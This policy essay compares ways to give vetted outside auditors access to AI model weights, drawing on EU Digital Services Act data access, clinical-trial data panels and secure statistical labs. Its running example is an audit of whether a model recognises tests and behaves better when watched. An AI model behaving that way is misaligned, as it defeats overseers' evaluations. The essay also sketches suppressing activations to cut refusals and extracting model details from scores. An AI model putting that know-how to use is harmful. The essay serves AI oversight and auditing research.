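Two of these offers went badly. In 2018, Facebook agreed to share data with outside academics through a project called Social Science One. The main dataset took almost two years to arrive, and in 2021 Facebook admitted that the data covered only about half of its American users. Facebook's parent company, Meta, also owned CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were spreading on its platforms. Many researchers and journalists relied on it until Meta shut it down in August 2024. The researchers couldn't do much except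 complain in either case. The 2026 placements of evaluators inside AI companies are voluntary in the same way.

### Applying for access

The strictest parts of the Act apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, minors and public security.

Researchers who study these risks can apply directly to the platform for public data, such as posts anyone can read, under Article 40(12). For data that only the platform can see, they apply under Article 40(4) to a Digital Services Coordinator, a public authority that each EU country has. The Coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision.

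Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe their application under Article 40(4). Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and political live streams on TikTok affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked TikTok for posts that its research interface did not reliably provide and for internal material, including user-reported content and TikTok's guidelines for enforcing its rules. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened, and the Irish coordinator refused the application on 19 February 2026.

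Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions that every applicant must meet. The team failed five of them.

| Condition | Typical evidence | The TikTok application |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | Employment contract | Failed |
| Independence from commercial interests | Signed declaration | Failed: too little detail |
| Disclosed funding | Funder, amount and duration | No objection reported |
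| Ability to keep the data secure and confidential | Letter from the university confirming its safeguards | Failed |
| Data and time frame necessary and proportionate | Reasons for each type of data | Failed |
| Research on systemic risks in the EU | Description of the project | No objection reported |
| Free publication of results | Commitment to publish | Failed: unclear what could be published without exposing personal data |

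The first failure occurred because, although the applicants worked full time at universities, they had submitted proof of this in a language other than English or Irish, the only two the Irish coordinator accepts. They had applied through the Dutch coordinator, as the Irish one encourages EU researchers to do, and had assumed that Dutch administrative law would apply. But the Dutch assessment was a non-binding opinion, and Irish law governed the whole procedure.

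Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for the refusal. They had prepared the application like a grant proposal for other academics to judge, but it was a legal request that a platform could challenge in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers and its data protection and security officers from the start. Timing was also a problem, as the Irish coordinator published its guidance for applicants in February 2026, and MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) appeared one day after the refusal.

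### From approval to data

If the Irish coordinator had approved the project, it would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request", a formal demand specifying what data TikTok must provide, how, and between which dates. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets the rules for this step. The European Commission adopted it in July 2025, and it took effect on 29 October.

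The delegated act requires platforms to publish a catalogue of the data they hold, with suggested conditions of access, so that researchers know what to ask for. The catalogue does not have to be complete, and researchers can request data it omits. The coordinator sets the conditions of access and is not bound by the platform's suggestions. It can have the data sent to the researchers or require them to work in a secure processing environment, a system that they log into without taking the data away. The operator of such an environment has to prevent unauthorised copying, record what each user does, and provide enough computing power for the project.

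TikTok could then have asked the coordinator to amend the request, but only on the grounds that it did not have the data or that sharing the data would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, including trade secrets. It might have argued, for example, that its enforcement guidelines would teach people how to avoid getting caught. It would also have had to propose another way of meeting the request, such as letting the team read the guidelines on a supervised computer. The coordinator would have weighed how likely and serious the harm was, and whether the existing conditions already prevented it. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify stricter conditions.

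A platform that loses this argument can ask for mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator does not have to take part, and its decision stands if the two sides fail to agree. The platform can also go to court at any point.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Ask for changes to the request | Platform | 15 days |
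| Decide on the changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Both | 20 working days |
| Finish the mediation | Both | 40 working days |

These limits add up to nearly eight months, not counting any extension or lawsuit. The platform must then deliver the data and documentation explaining it, and may not stop researchers from using standard analytical tools unless the request allows that restriction.

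### The first year

By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official told Brandstätter that no researcher had obtained access by then, but thought the process was improving (*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

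Four months later, coordinators had still approved no applications, according to notes on a September talk by Katrin Weller, of the German social science institute GESIS, in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Weller said that coordinators examined applications very closely, often over several rounds. Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results. They probably meant that AlgorithmWatch had applied for access. AlgorithmWatch describes only a request, made in the first week, for figures on how many people still visit websites after reading an AI Overview.

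Weller also described the data catalogues as underdeveloped and highly superficial. This is a serious weakness because researchers have to justify each type of data they want and may have to guess what a platform stores. They also have to apply separately for each platform, which slows comparisons between platforms.

The Commission has enforced the rules on public data more forcefully. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome, often leaving researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December, it fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers, using misleading verification badges and keeping a poor archive of its advertisements. X had imposed restrictive eligibility rules, slow reviews and tight quotas, and had blocked researchers from collecting public posts automatically, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher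 access to data under the DSA*. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* adds that the Commission objected to X charging for access and rejecting researchers from outside the EU.

That decision shows how a company can formally comply while making access useless, and AI developers could do the same to auditors by setting quotas on computing time. But the decision concerned public data, and nobody knows how platforms will respond to a reasoned request for internal data, because they have not had to answer one. The law firm Matheson noted in 2026 that the Irish coordinator had not yet used its power to make such requests.

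The first year is therefore good evidence that public approval can be extremely slow, but weak evidence about the rest of the system. Some of the delay comes from new rules and inexperienced applicants and should shrink, but some looks permanent because one Irish regulator has to make the final decision on most applications.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

Article 40 now covers one AI chatbot, ChatGPT. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and the additional duties apply by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first chatbot designated under the Act (Stanciuc 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*), and it was still the only one in October, when Peers updated his summary of the law (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

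The label is odd because much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no search, although its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU. The label also limits what researchers can ask for. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the ordinary chat function might still be covered as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI also has to assess. They argue that the design of the underlying model is relevant to the search function too, because it affects which sources ChatGPT picks and how it presents them.

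The test-recognition audit could fit this framework. OpenAI has to assess ChatGPT's risks, including those to minors and to users' mental well-being. That assessment would be too optimistic if the model behaved better in tests than in ordinary use. The Act allows vetted researchers to study such risks and the measures a company takes against them. The researchers probably could not examine a model that OpenAI uses only internally, even a dangerous one, because it is not part of the service.

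It is less clear whether researchers could get weights. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the Act nor the delegated act defines "data", and argues that platforms exploit the gap by treating data as predefined, anonymised datasets. The delegated act's examples are broader, and include users' profiles, information used to personalise recommendations, data on moderation systems, and the results of trials of new features. These are mostly records of what a service contains or has done, whereas the weights are part of the system that runs it. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it owes researchers only the records.

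Activations raise a further problem because they do not exist until somebody runs the model, and the delegated act gives the non-existence of data as an example of a valid objection. A researcher could avoid this objection by requesting access to the weights inside a secure processing environment. The environment's operator would have to provide enough computing power, and OpenAI could not ban standard analytical tools unless the coordinator agreed. The researcher could then record activations and compute gradients without holding a copy of the model. Although the law was written with social media in mind, it would then provide something very close to what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access.

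A coordinator would have to accept this reading first, and OpenAI would surely challenge it. A researcher could more safely ask for records, such as the results of OpenAI's safety tests and data on how the model responded to similar requests in ordinary use. A large gap between the two would suggest that the model recognises tests, though it would not reveal how.

The Act may change. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that on 4 December the Commission opened a call for evidence on the Act, including the range of services it covers. Researchers could use the call to ask for a proper category for AI services and a definition of data that states whether weights are included.

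### Using the same procedure for weights

If a legislature adapted Article 40 to cover model weights instead of platform data, the most valuable part to keep would be the requirement that companies justify their objections. To object to an approved auditor's access, a developer would have to name a specific danger, support the claim and suggest an alternative. It could not refuse because the timing was bad or because it disliked the auditor's earlier work. If a developer said that activations from every layer would expose its architecture, the authority could let the auditor analyse them inside the developer's systems and take out only the results.

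Outside researchers, rather than the company, would also choose what to investigate. This is an advantage over the AI Act too, under which only the Commission can start an evaluation. Under an Article 40 procedure, a university team that suspected a flaw in a model could propose its own audit.

The publication requirement is also worth copying. Coordinators have to publish an overview of each reasoned request, including the data requested and the conditions of access, and update it if the request changes. Under a similar rule for AI audits, the public would learn, for example, that an auditor had asked to change a model's activations and that the authority had allowed it only to read them. In a voluntary arrangement, such a restriction could easily stay secret.

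Catalogues would help if developers took them more seriously than the platforms have. A useful one would list the models in service, the saved checkpoints, the interpretability tools the developer already has and the safety tests it has run. Auditors can hardly ask for a checkpoint from before a flaw appeared if they don't know the checkpoint exists. Competitors would learn something about a developer's training schedule from a public list of checkpoints, so vetted auditors should probably see more detail than the public.

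A law on access to weights would need much stricter security rules than the Digital Services Act. A leaked collection of TikTok posts can seriously harm the people in it, but it is not a working product, as stolen weights are. The delegated act leaves the required level of security to be settled case by case, and it allows a coordinator to send data to researchers in suitable cases, which would be reckless with the weights of a leading model. According to Weller, applicants must follow ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security. A university can meet that standard without being able to stop a state hacking group, so a law on weights should require auditors to work on the developer's machines or in an equally secure facility.

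The conditions for applicants would exclude many of the people best able to do the work, because much of the expertise in interpretability is inside the developers or at companies that sell related services. Goodfire, for example, would have trouble showing independence from commercial interests. A nonprofit such as METR or Transluce might qualify if research is its main purpose. Relaxing the independence condition would let in more skilled auditors but make audits somewhat less independent. A reasonable compromise would be to require a qualified independent lead, who could bring in commercial specialists for specific tasks if the specialists' clients were disclosed.

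The authority needs expertise too. A media regulator can judge whether a study of election videos needs three years of data, but it is much less likely to know whether a proposed analysis could be used to reconstruct weights, or whether an auditor who asks for gradients could manage with activations. The delegated act lets coordinators consult outside experts who have no financial or personal ties to the company or the applicants, but such experts may be hard to find in a field this small. Giving the decisions to one specialised body for the whole EU, such as the Commission's AI Office, would make more sense than expecting 27 national authorities to hire their own interpretability researchers.

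Speed is the hardest problem. An eight-month wait might be tolerable for a study of a past election, but it is too long for an audit that has to finish before a model's release. Article 40 also requires researchers to specify in advance the data they need. If auditors had to apply again each time they needed more access, they would ask for far too much at the start.

Part of the delay comes from vetting the researchers again for every project. Three of the Dutch team's five failures concerned affiliation, independence and security, which would be much the same for their next study. An authority for AI audits could check those things once, renew its approval every year, and have a pool of cleared auditors ready before a model existed. For each audit, it would then judge only the question, the models and the permitted operations. A limit of 20 working days seems realistic for that decision,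 and two or three days for deciding on extensions that the original approval had anticipated.

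## Approval by an independent panel, as with clinical trial data

A company can voluntarily let an outside body choose who examines its work. In 2014, Johnson & Johnson began letting a group at Yale University decide which outside researchers could analyse the patient records from its clinical trials. By January 2025 the group had approved 431 proposals, according to Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025). An AI developer could also let an independent panel choose its auditors. OpenAI kept that choice for itself in its 2026 pilot.

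### How Yale decides

The group is the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project. Its co-founder Joseph Ross summed up Johnson & Johnson's position as "if you want to use our data, go ask Yale" in Clinical Research News' *Johnson & Johnson Invests More Data In YODA Project* (2017). *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*, by Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues (2018), gives the fullest account of how this works. Several of them worked for Johnson & Johnson, so the account comes from people with a stake in the project, but YODA also posts its decisions for anyone to check.

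An applicant to Yale's YODA project names the lead researcher and key staff, and describes the scientific purpose, the trials requested and the planned analysis. Everyone involved also discloses conflicts of interest and completes training on the rules, as the National Academy of Medicine's *Sharing Health Data* (2022) describes. Reviewers then judge the proposal without knowing who wrote it or is funding it. They ask whether the purpose is clear, whether the work would add to general medical knowledge, and whether the requested data can answer the question. They also ask whether summary figures would be enough instead of individual records, much like asking an AI auditor to use the lowest level of access that works. If the reviewers cannot judge the science, they consult outside experts with no ties to the project or the company.

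Johnson & Johnson's staff mostly check facts, such as whether the data exist, whether they can remove identifying details, and whether anyone is already doing a similar analysis. A similar analysis is not a reason to refuse, according to the Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*. In one case, an applicant wanted to study why patients had failed screening for the company's cancer trials. The company warned that the trials had not always recorded the reasons, but the applicant went ahead.

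Yale and the researchers' institution then sign a renewable one-year data use agreement. The researchers may use the data only for the purpose they described, may not use it for lawsuits or commercial purposes, and may not try to identify patients. They must report notable safety findings to the company, which has a legal duty to pass them on to regulators. Few AI developers have such a duty, which is another reason to let auditors report directly to a public authority.

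Researchers analyze the records on a secure platform and cannot download them. YODA allows exceptions if the researcher justifies them, for example when a project needs software that the platform cannot run. Early users found the platform hard to learn, and it sometimes shut down and lost their work.

Researchers must make their findings public, preferably in a journal or at a scientific meeting. They send YODA a copy of each manuscript beforehand so that it can track progress. Those who abandon a project must still give YODA a summary to post. For five years after finishing, researchers can reopen the data to answer questions about their results, but not to start new analyses. Johnson & Johnson pays for the arrangement.

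### What the owner still controls

The panel can approve access only to data that the company has agreed to share. By August 2018, researchers had asked about 207 Johnson & Johnson trials that were not on YODA's list, and 83 were unavailable. Of those, 26 were still running or had ended less than 18 months earlier, and 17 concerned products that regulators had not yet approved. In 11 cases, another company shared the rights and had not agreed to share the data.

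The problem was worse at ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, a website shared by several large drug companies. By September 2022, researchers had asked about 1,791 unlisted studies and the companies had turned down 1,034, according to totals added up from the company figures on the site's *Metrics* page. No independent panel reviewed those refusals. An AI developer could similarly accept every decision its panel made and still leave its riskiest internal model off the list. The agreement should therefore define which models are covered, such as every model above a certain size that the developer has trained, and require the developer to justify exceptions.

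The website's panel has a chair and three members. It explains its refusals, but according to *Review of Requests*, one of the site's help pages, researchers cannot appeal them.

Vivli, a nonprofit platform with data from 59 contributors, gives those contributors more discretion. Under Vivli's *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025), a panel reviews a request only if the contributor has opted to use one, and only after the contributor has checked whether the request is feasible. Vivli also requires each team to include a qualified statistician, which YODA does not. This rule is worth copying, because YODA found that some researchers abandoned projects for lack of statistical skill. A panel for access to model weights could require each team to include someone who has already used the proposed method on an open model.

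A data owner can also withdraw from the arrangement. YODA's first partner, the device maker Medtronic, stopped sharing its data in 2015 after a year and a half without new requests. A developer might withdraw for worse reasons, so it should have to give a year's notice and let approved audits finish.

### Requests, delays and publications

| | YODA, Johnson & Johnson data (August 2018) | ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (April 2024) | Vivli (October 2026) |
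|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 757 | 2,233 |
| Approved | 90 | 484 | 1,054 |
| Refused | 0 | 91 rejected or told to resubmit, 26 more failed the initial checks | 281 |
| Withdrawn | 8, including closed requests | 161, at any stage | 865 |
| Publications | 12 | 129 | 646 |
| Waiting time | Current targets: 30 days to decide, 30 more to provide data | Median of 5 months to access | 2–3 months to approval |

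These waiting times are approximate. The five-month figure is based on only four proposals from 2021, and the Vivli figure comes from the data statement of a cancer study, *Predictive biomarkers for survival benefit with ramucirumab in urothelial cancer*. On ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, the panel's review took an average of one month. Company checks, contracts and data preparation took up most of the rest, so a faster panel alone would not shorten the wait much.

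Panels rarely refuse anyone. By August 2018, YODA had rejected none of its 100 proposals, though it had sent 36 back for changes. Many projects fail later because the researchers run out of time or interest. Of the 82 YODA projects that had received data, 19 had been abandoned and only 11 had led to a publication. The numbers have improved since, partly because older projects have had time to finish and partly because YODA now checks every year whether researchers are still working on their projects. By January 2026, 166 projects had produced 215 publications.

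Most researchers didn't use the data to check the companies' claims. Only 24 of the first 100 YODA requests aimed to validate earlier results, and the Pink Sheet's *Open Trial Databases Not Widely Popular* reports that an early study of three platforms also found few such requests. Researchers have more to gain from a new finding than from confirming an old one. A panel for AI audits should therefore commission some audits itself. If it only waits for proposals, it may get a lot of interpretability research and very little auditing.

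### Publishing reports with the secrets blacked out

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, publishes companies' study reports instead of choosing who may see them. Under its Policy 0070, anyone who registers and accepts the terms of use can read the reports supporting an application to sell a medicine. The company proposes which passages to black out as commercially confidential and must justify its choices. The agency reviews the proposal, the company revises it in line with the agency's recommendations, and a labelled black box marks each cut in the published version. EMA's *Clinical data publication* says that clinical data are generally not considered commercially confidential.

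This would suit AI audit reports well. When Anthropic redacted METR's assessment, the company decided what competitors could learn from it. Under a version of Policy 0070, it would have had to justify each redaction to an outside body. But that body would need enough staff to keep up with the reviews. EMA stopped publishing at the end of 2018 because it was moving to Amsterdam, and the pandemic then delayed its return. Except for COVID-19 products, publication did not resume until 2023. In 2025 the agency published 5,370 documents from 92 procedures, according to its *Key figures in 2025*.

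Two drug companies went to court over EMA's decisions to release reports under a separate EU law that lets people request documents from public bodies. PTC Therapeutics objected to the release of a clinical study report for a human medicine, and MSD Animal Health objected to the release of toxicology reports for a veterinary medicine. EMA had already removed some passages, but the companies argued that it should have presumed the entire reports were confidential.

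The EU's Court of Justice rejected both appeals on 22 January 2020. It held that an agency may presume that a type of document is confidential but does not have to, and can examine each document instead. A company that objects must identify the passages and explain, before the agency decides, how releasing them would foreseeably harm its commercial interests. A general warning about misuse is not enough, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020). Bore (2020), in *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*, notes that the Court's Advocate General had advised the opposite.

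The same law covers documents held by the European Commission, so somebody could use it to request an audit report that a developer had submitted under the AI Act. The rulings would be of limited help, because the Commission could still choose to presume such reports confidential. The rulings also concern written reports, which are much safer to release than weights.

### The reanalysis of Study 329

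SmithKline Beecham, now GSK, sponsored a trial called Study 329, which enrolled 275 adolescents with major depression at twelve psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada between 1994 and 1997. For eight weeks, the patients took paroxetine (sold as Paxil), the older drug imipramine, or a placebo. In 2001, Martin Keller and colleagues published the results and concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" for adolescents (quoted by 1boringoldman in *study 329 vi*). Three years later, New York's attorney general sued GSK for fraud, accusing it of suppressing and misreporting trial data (*Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*).

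In June 2013, a group of researchers asked GSK whether it would publish a corrected version. It did not offer to, and later wrote that the article reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors. An outside team therefore reanalysed the trial and published the results in the BMJ, a medical journal. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, describe three sets of material:

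- The company's own study report was publicly available on GSK's website.
- Data on individual patients were on an online system, for users whom GSK had approved.
- After negotiation, GSK added about 77,000 pages of case report forms, which the trial's doctors had filled in for each patient. The team could read these only through a remote desktop.

The remote desktop made the forms so slow to inspect that effectively only one person could do the job. The team gave up on reading them all and read only those of 93 of the 275 patients: 85 who had dropped out and 8 others known to have become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing from these forms.

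Neither drug worked better than the placebo on any outcome that the trial's protocol had specified in advance. On the main depression scale, which runs from 0 to 52, scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine, 9.0 with imipramine and 9.1 with the placebo. The protocol had treated a difference of 4 points as clinically meaningful. The 2001 article based its favourable conclusion on four measures that were not in the protocol. In its study report, GSK attributed these measures to an analysis plan written about two months before the researchers learned which patients had received which treatment. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked for evidence of this plan but never received any.

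The harms were also worse than reported.

| Patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The company had recorded most of these events as "emotional lability". The new count depends partly on judgement. Le Noury and colleagues included the weeks when patients were coming off the drugs, and they acknowledge that others might classify a few cases differently. They still concluded that paroxetine was ineffective and unsafe in this trial.

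The team needed surprisingly little of the hardest material, the case report forms, to reach that conclusion. They showed that the drug had not worked by applying the company's protocol to the company's data, and they could count the suicidal patients from the study report. The forms showed that the company's list of side effects was incomplete. For the 31 paroxetine patients whose forms the team read, the list had left out 23 events, 12 of them psychiatric. These patients were mostly dropouts, so the list may have been more accurate for everyone else. An AI auditor should likewise get the developer's test plans and raw results, and compare them with what the developer published, before spending months on activations.

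### A patient record and a working model

Several parts of the clinical system would be easy to apply to model audits. A developer could leave access decisions to an outside panel and say only whether a checkpoint exists, how much computing the audit would need and whether a specific operation would expose a secret. The panel could publish each proposal and decision. The developer could also set up access to a checkpoint only when an auditor requests it. YODA prepares trial data only on request, and by 2018 researchers had requested 68% of its listed trials, compared with about 15% on platforms that prepared everything in advance.

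Blind review needs to be adapted because someone has to check an auditor's identity, employer and security before giving them access to the weights. One group could make these checks while another judges the audit's question without knowing who proposed it, so that a weak proposal is not approved because its author is well known.

The larger difference is that a model, unlike a trial's records, can carry out new tasks, including harmful ones. Sharing patient records mainly endangers patients' privacy, and a company can greatly reduce that risk by removing identifying details first. No similar step works for weights, because the numbers an auditor needs to study are the same ones that let the model help with a cyberattack. A panel for AI audits would have to ask whether any request to fine-tune a model or suppress its refusals would create something dangerous, a question YODA's reviewers don't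 face when they assess a proposed analysis. The panel would therefore need security specialists as well as scientists.

Many AI audits also have to finish before a release, whereas researchers could still learn something important from Study 329 more than 15 years after it ended. Clinical platforms mostly share data after regulators have approved a product, so they offer little evidence about how a panel would cope with a pre-release deadline. Panels could start with models that developers have withdrawn from service. Delays would matter less, developers would have fewer commercial secrets to lose, and the findings could still be useful if newer models were trained in similar ways.

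### Plans for work that cannot be fully planned

Study 329 is a good argument for making auditors register their analysis in advance, and auditors using interpretability have even more ways to pick a convenient result. Suppose an auditor fits a probe at every layer of the hypothetical 100-layer model to see whether the model recognises tests, and each probe has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even if the model recognises nothing, about five probes will indicate that it does. A hostile auditor could report only those five. If the model did recognise tests, a friendly auditor could report only the layers where the probe missed this.

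An interpretability auditor can't write a complete plan in advance, because they may not know which layer matters until the probes have run, or which pattern to suppress until someone has worked out what it represents.

Researchers often depart from detailed plans even when they are working with finished medical data. A study presented at the Peer Review Congress (2022) compared 48 YODA proposals with the resulting articles. No article matched its proposal in every detail, most often because the researchers had used fewer trials than they had requested. However, 33 kept exactly the same overall objective and 39 used the same broad statistical methods. Ross and colleagues wrote in 2018 that all the projects submitted for publication by then had carried out the analyses they proposed, which now looks only broadly true.

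Since broad methods survive better than details, the panel could approve a class of methods instead of each analysis. For the test-recognition audit, the approval might look like this:

| | Fixed by the panel | Left to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model behave better when it recognises a test? | Which kinds of test to examine first |
| Models | The current model and two named checkpoints | The order |
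| Methods | Recording activations, fitting probes, suppressing patterns | Layers, types of probe, which patterns to suppress |
| Results taken out | Probes, accuracy figures and charts, up to 10 MB a day | Which ones are worth taking |
| Needs further approval | Fine-tuning, gradients, any other checkpoint | Nothing |

The auditor would log every analysis, including failed ones, so that readers could see how many attempts came before a striking result. A single panel member could approve small extensions. Because a composition attack could combine several permitted operations, the limit on output should apply to the audit as a whole.

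A class approval controls what the auditor can do, but does not stop the auditor from choosing flattering results. To guard against that, the auditor could split the 2,000 prompts in half and explore freely with the first thousand. The auditor would then register a precise prediction with the panel, for example that suppressing a particular pattern in layer 40 will cut refusals of dangerous requests from 98% to below 80%, and test it once on the other thousand. The report would present everything else as exploratory, as Le Noury and colleagues think researchers should do with outcomes they add after a trial has begun. The drawback is that each half has fewer prompts.

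A more expensive check is to have two groups analyse the same data independently, as YODA did in its first project with Medtronic's data on a bone-growth product. According to *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials*, separate teams reviewed the two draft reports and did not communicate with each other. If two groups of AI auditors examined the same model and found the same pattern, a developer would find it hard to blame the result on one group's choices. Using two groups also doubles the number of outsiders with access, so a panel should probably reserve this check for audits that could stop a release.

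## Analysis in a controlled environment

An approved auditor still needs somewhere to work. Statistical offices have faced a similar problem for decades, because economists want to study individual tax records and census forms that the offices may not hand over. Instead, the offices let economists analyze the records in a controlled environment.

### The Five Safes

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs its Secure Research Service according to a framework called the Five Safes. The last column of the table shows how each could apply to a model audit.

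| Safe | What ONS requires | A version for model audits |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Valuable, ethical research with clear public benefits | An approved question, such as whether the model recognises tests |
| People | Trained and accredited researchers | Auditors who have passed checks on skill, security and conflicts of interest |
| Settings | Access only through ONS's secure systems | The developer's machines, or an equally secure host |
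| Data | Records without identifying details | Public or invented prompts in place of customers' messages |
| Outputs | A check on every result | A check for weights, trade secrets and dangerous details |

These rules don't give data owners the "complete assurance" that ONS claims, because a researcher can remember a number and tell someone else. The framework is more useful for deciding how to make up for a weak protection with a stronger one. For example, ONS's *Service updates* describes four access levels for datasets. Researchers may use some datasets from home, but others only in a safe room.

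Replacing customers' messages protects the customers but does nothing for the weights, so the other four safes have to be stricter.

ONS also accredits people separately from projects. ADR UK, a programme for research on government records, reports in *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025) that over 6,000 researchers are accredited, about 1,900 of them active at any time. In July 2026, ONS listed 868 current projects, including 254 that had started in the past year. The pool of cleared auditors suggested earlier could work the same way.

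### Inside a US research data centre

The US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers are secure labs, mostly on university campuses and in Federal Reserve Banks. An economist who wants to use the Census Bureau's confidential records on companies first submits a proposal. According to the bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, at least two subject experts review it, as do specialists in policy, confidentiality and data availability. The bureau's own review takes up to 12 weeks.

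The economist has to show that public data would not be enough and that the project will benefit the bureau's own programmes. AI developers should not be allowed to copy the second condition by requiring audits to benefit them, because a good audit may be bad for the developer.

The economist then needs "special sworn status", which involves fingerprints, a background check, an interview and an oath. The process takes at least three to four months and starts only after the bureau has approved the project, so the total wait can reach six or seven months. Applicants must also have lived in the US for three of the past five years, which would exclude most of a British evaluator's staff.

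Staffing probably contributes more to these delays than high demand does. The shared portal for all the main federal statistical agencies received only 317 applications in 2025, according to the SAP Governance Board's *2025 SAP Annual Report*. In a survey described in The Census Project's *What Do Public Data Users Actually Need Right Now?* (2026), users reported that approvals had stretched from days to months and that staff cuts had left them with nobody to call.

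The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers' *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) sets out the rules for the centers' labs. The computers have no hard drives and only display work that runs on Census Bureau servers elsewhere. Researchers have no internet access and may not bring in laptops or USB drives. They may not take out handwritten notes of unreleased results, or open the door to a colleague who has forgotten a badge. Anyone who leaks confidential information can face a fine of up to $250,000 and five years in prison, and the duty of confidentiality lasts for life.

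The criminal penalty would be worth copying in rules on access to model weights, because it would deter the staff of a small nonprofit that could never pay damages for a stolen model.

Inside the lab, the economist can run an analysis, look at the result and immediately try another. The bureau checks only what researchers take out of the lab, and it tells them to allow six weeks for the check. It checks results faster if they show only whether an effect is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant.

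Checkers also have to consider what they have already released. Suppose one table gives the average salary of 20 employees as $50,000, and a later one gives the average for 19 of them as $49,000. Both figures look harmless, but together they reveal the missing person's salary:

```
20 × $50,000 − 19 × $49,000 = $69,000
```

This is probably why the Census Bureau discourages researchers from releasing intermediate results, which it says can limit what they can release later. An auditor who exports many slightly different averages of a model's activations creates the same problem.

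### Sending code to the records

OpenSAFELY keeps researchers away from the records altogether. A team led from the University of Oxford and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine built it in 2020 to study COVID-19 using the records of family doctors in England. It works in four steps:

1. The researcher writes a program that selects the patients and analyses their records.
2. The researcher tests the program on dummy data, which describe invented patients in the same format as the real ones.
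3. OpenSAFELY runs the finished program on the real records, in the data centres of the companies that already store them. A public log shows every run.
4. Trained checkers review the resulting tables and charts before releasing them.

The first study used the records of 17 million adults to find out who was most likely to die of COVID-19, and *Nature* published it within months of the project's start. Such a system can therefore produce results quickly when the question is clear. The log also makes it harder to hide failed attempts, such as probes that found nothing.

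In a model audit, an open model with a similar design could replace the dummy data. The auditor would get the code working on the open model, then submit it to run on the real one. Testing this way would catch most bugs but would not tell the auditor what to look for. Epidemiologists knew before they saw any records that age and diabetes might matter, while an interpretability auditor often has no such hypotheses to start from.

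OpenSAFELY's method is therefore best for confirming a result. An auditor who has explored the first thousand prompts and registered a prediction could submit one program to test it on the second thousand, and would need to see only the answer.

### Remote experiments with NDIF

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a US government-funded service, led by Northeastern University, for experiments on the internals of large open models. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service runs the models on a supercomputer at the University of Illinois and is free for researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator. Anyone can download the models, so NDIF does not need to keep them secret. It exists because few academics can afford to run them. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) note in *NNsight and NDIF* that a model with 530 billion weights needs a terabyte of memory on specialised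 chips.

Researchers use NDIF through a software library called nnsight. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, a researcher writes code on a laptop as if the model were running there. nnsight converts the code into an "intervention graph" instead of running it. The graph lists the operations to perform and where in the model to perform them. The laptop sends the graph to NDIF, which inserts the operations into the model's normal computation and sends back only the values the researcher asked to save.

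One of their examples uses a Llama model with 8 billion weights. In plain words, the request is:

```
Prompt:  "The truth is the"
Change:  in layer 16, at the last token, set activations 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10
Return:  the model's scores for every possible next token
```

NDIF runs the model normally up to layer 16, overwrites the three activations and lets the model finish. The model then gives an answer with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth". Without having a copy of the model, the researcher has shown that these three activations can control its answer.

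This request returns far more than the researcher needs. The Llama model has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and the researcher receives a score for each of them to find the highest. With a secret model, a collection of such scores would reveal the model's width, as Carlini and colleagues showed with OpenAI's models. If the request also had the server pick the highest score, the server would return only one token.

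The test-recognition audit could work the same way. One request would record activations for the 2,000 prompts, fit a probe on the server and return its accuracy. A second would suppress the pattern the probe found and return the number of refusals. The results of the whole audit could fit on a page. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that nnsight also supports gradients and training, so most of the methods an auditor might want are available.

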